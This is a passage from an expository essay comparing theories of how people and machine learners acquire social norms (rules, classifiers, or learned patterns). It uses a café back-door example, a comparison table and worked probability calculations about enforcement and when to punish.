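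In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect than Bob's request and would come to mind in many more situations. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need a memory to know not to eat it, because that knowledge is part of the trained model.

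Sanctions also provide information. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, you change what your friend expects of people in that role, even though the prime minister can't hear you and so isn't punished. Likewise, a newcomer who hears a hiss becomes less likely to predict that someone like her would use the front door, even if hisses don't bother her.

None of these steps requires her to maximize a reward. She can list her options and choose the one with the highest expected value, but the theory treats this as a learned practice that some communities enforce. Economists, for example, may reject a paper that violates the axioms of expected utility.

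Leibo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of norm. Explicit norms are rules people can state, such as laws. A newly learned one is stored as a memory and affects behavior only when it comes to mind. Repetition builds implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, into the trained model. People follow these automatically and struggle to put them into words. An explicit norm can become implicit with enough practice.

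When an implicit norm conflicts with an explicit one, the theory predicts that people will follow the implicit norm. A woman who feels she ought to give to a distant charity may talk herself out of it by noting that richer people don't give, but she can't easily talk herself out of a habit. The café's regulars might therefore keep walking to the back door for weeks after the owner put up a sign inviting them to use the front. The paper compares this to language models, where retraining changes behavior more reliably than prompting does.

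### Rule, classifier or pattern?

These accounts disagree about what a learner acquires when it learns a norm. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's account, it is mainly a rule with a language-like structure. In the berry agents, it is a network that scores scenes, and in Leibo and colleagues' theory, it is a person's tendency to continue situations in a certain way. The table lists what each account implies for the back-door norm. The entries are inferences from the theories, which nobody has tested against one another on these points.

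| | Rule | Classifier | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courier who never sat down | The norm applies if the rule's wording covers him | The norm applies if he resembles people who were punished | He does what couriers usually do in such places |
| Asked to explain herself | She can state the rule she used | She can report only a score | She gives a plausible reason, which may not be the real one |
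| Nobody is watching | It depends on her built-in cost | She complies only if someone may find out later | She complies out of habit, unless being alone makes it a different kind of situation |

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan disagree with Leibo and colleagues mainly about how much of social life explicit rules cover. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rules also sort behavior into permitted and forbidden, so they are classifiers whose workings people can read. Leibo and colleagues accept that some norms are explicit rules, and they too define norms by what a community sanctions.

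Implicit norms are the biggest difficulty for the rule account. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan concede that some practices and rituals may be better represented as habits. But they reply that if norms had no language-like structure, people would find it hard to combine them, apply them to new cases or argue about them. A regular who says "but he's only delivering milk" is proposing an exception to a rule, and the others can accept it without first watching many couriers.

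The classifier can't take part in that argument. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest a network that processes short video clips instead of single images, which would let the classifier learn a wider range of norms but still wouldn't give it reasons. But recognizing a violation doesn't always require reasons, and the classifier can learn from sanctions without a list of rules.

One objection to the pattern account is that people respond to incentives. If shops raise the price of coffee, people of all kinds buy less of it. Leibo and colleagues don't deny this, but reply that a goal can be part of the scratchpad. Given the goal of maximizing quarterly profits, a model trained on business writing will continue with profitable actions. They argue that their theory is simpler because it needs one mechanism, whereas a theory of reward maximization also needs someone to specify what each person wants.

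That reply may be flexible enough to explain opposite results. The theory easily accounts for the day-care result, since the fine changed the parents' answer to "what kind of situation is this?" from a favor to a purchase. But if lateness had fallen, the theory could have explained that too, as parents doing what people do when threatened with a fine. It places in a person's memories and training the detail that other theories place in preferences, and these are no easier to measure. The paper reinterprets earlier findings and reports no new experiment.

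One way to test whether a learner follows a norm or only avoids penalties is to lower the chance of punishment, say from 30% to 10%, and make sure everyone knows. A learner moved only by penalties should start violating the norm at once. Someone following an implicit norm should change slowly, as she sees other people change. Someone with a strong built-in aversion to breaking the norm wouldn't change at all, so an experiment would need to follow people for some time to tell her apart from the slow changer.

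The accounts also differ on how far to trust a learner's explanation of its own behavior. Leibo and colleagues cite research on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When the right hemisphere prompted an action, the verbal left hemisphere confidently invented a reason for it. If a machine learns norms as patterns, the reasons it gives could be equally unreliable. A planner that uses written rules can at least show which rule changed its choice.

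### Does a competent member have to punish?

A newcomer who always leaves by the back seems to have learned the norm, even if she never hisses at anyone. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell's definition of normative competence doesn't require her to sanction others.

A community made up of such newcomers would struggle to keep the norm, however, if some members comply only out of fear. If 20 regulars are present and each has an independent 5% chance of punishing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If quiet newcomers replace ten of the regulars, it falls to 40%, which still deters someone who would gain 1 from a violation and lose 5 if punished. With only four regulars left, it is 18.5%, below the 20% needed for deterrence, and people who comply only out of fear start using the front door. The community could lose many of its enforcers without any visible change and then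 lose the norm quite suddenly.

The orchard agents' built-in cost keeps them in line without enforcement, but designers can't install such a cost in the café's human customers.

Children begin enforcing norms early. Leibo and colleagues cite studies in which two- and three-year-olds objected to norm violations, and six-year-olds gave something up to punish selfishness. It is less clear whether machines should enforce norms too. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that maintaining a norm takes effort that may not be worthwhile. A learner can also be wrong about the norm. If the orchard learner had punished violations of norms it had wrongly inferred, it would have hurt innocent agents and misled anyone learning from its behavior.

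A learner should need more confidence in a norm to punish others than to comply with it. Suppose that complying with a false norm does 1 unit of harm, breaking a real one does 5, punishing an innocent person does 10, and letting an offender go does 2. The learner should then comply once it is more than about 17% sure that the norm is real, but punish only once it is more than about 83% sure. Between those thresholds, a newcomer who suspects that people are supposed to leave by the back door could ask someone heading for the front whether people usually use the back. If the newcomer is wrong, the question does little harm, and the answer may correct her.
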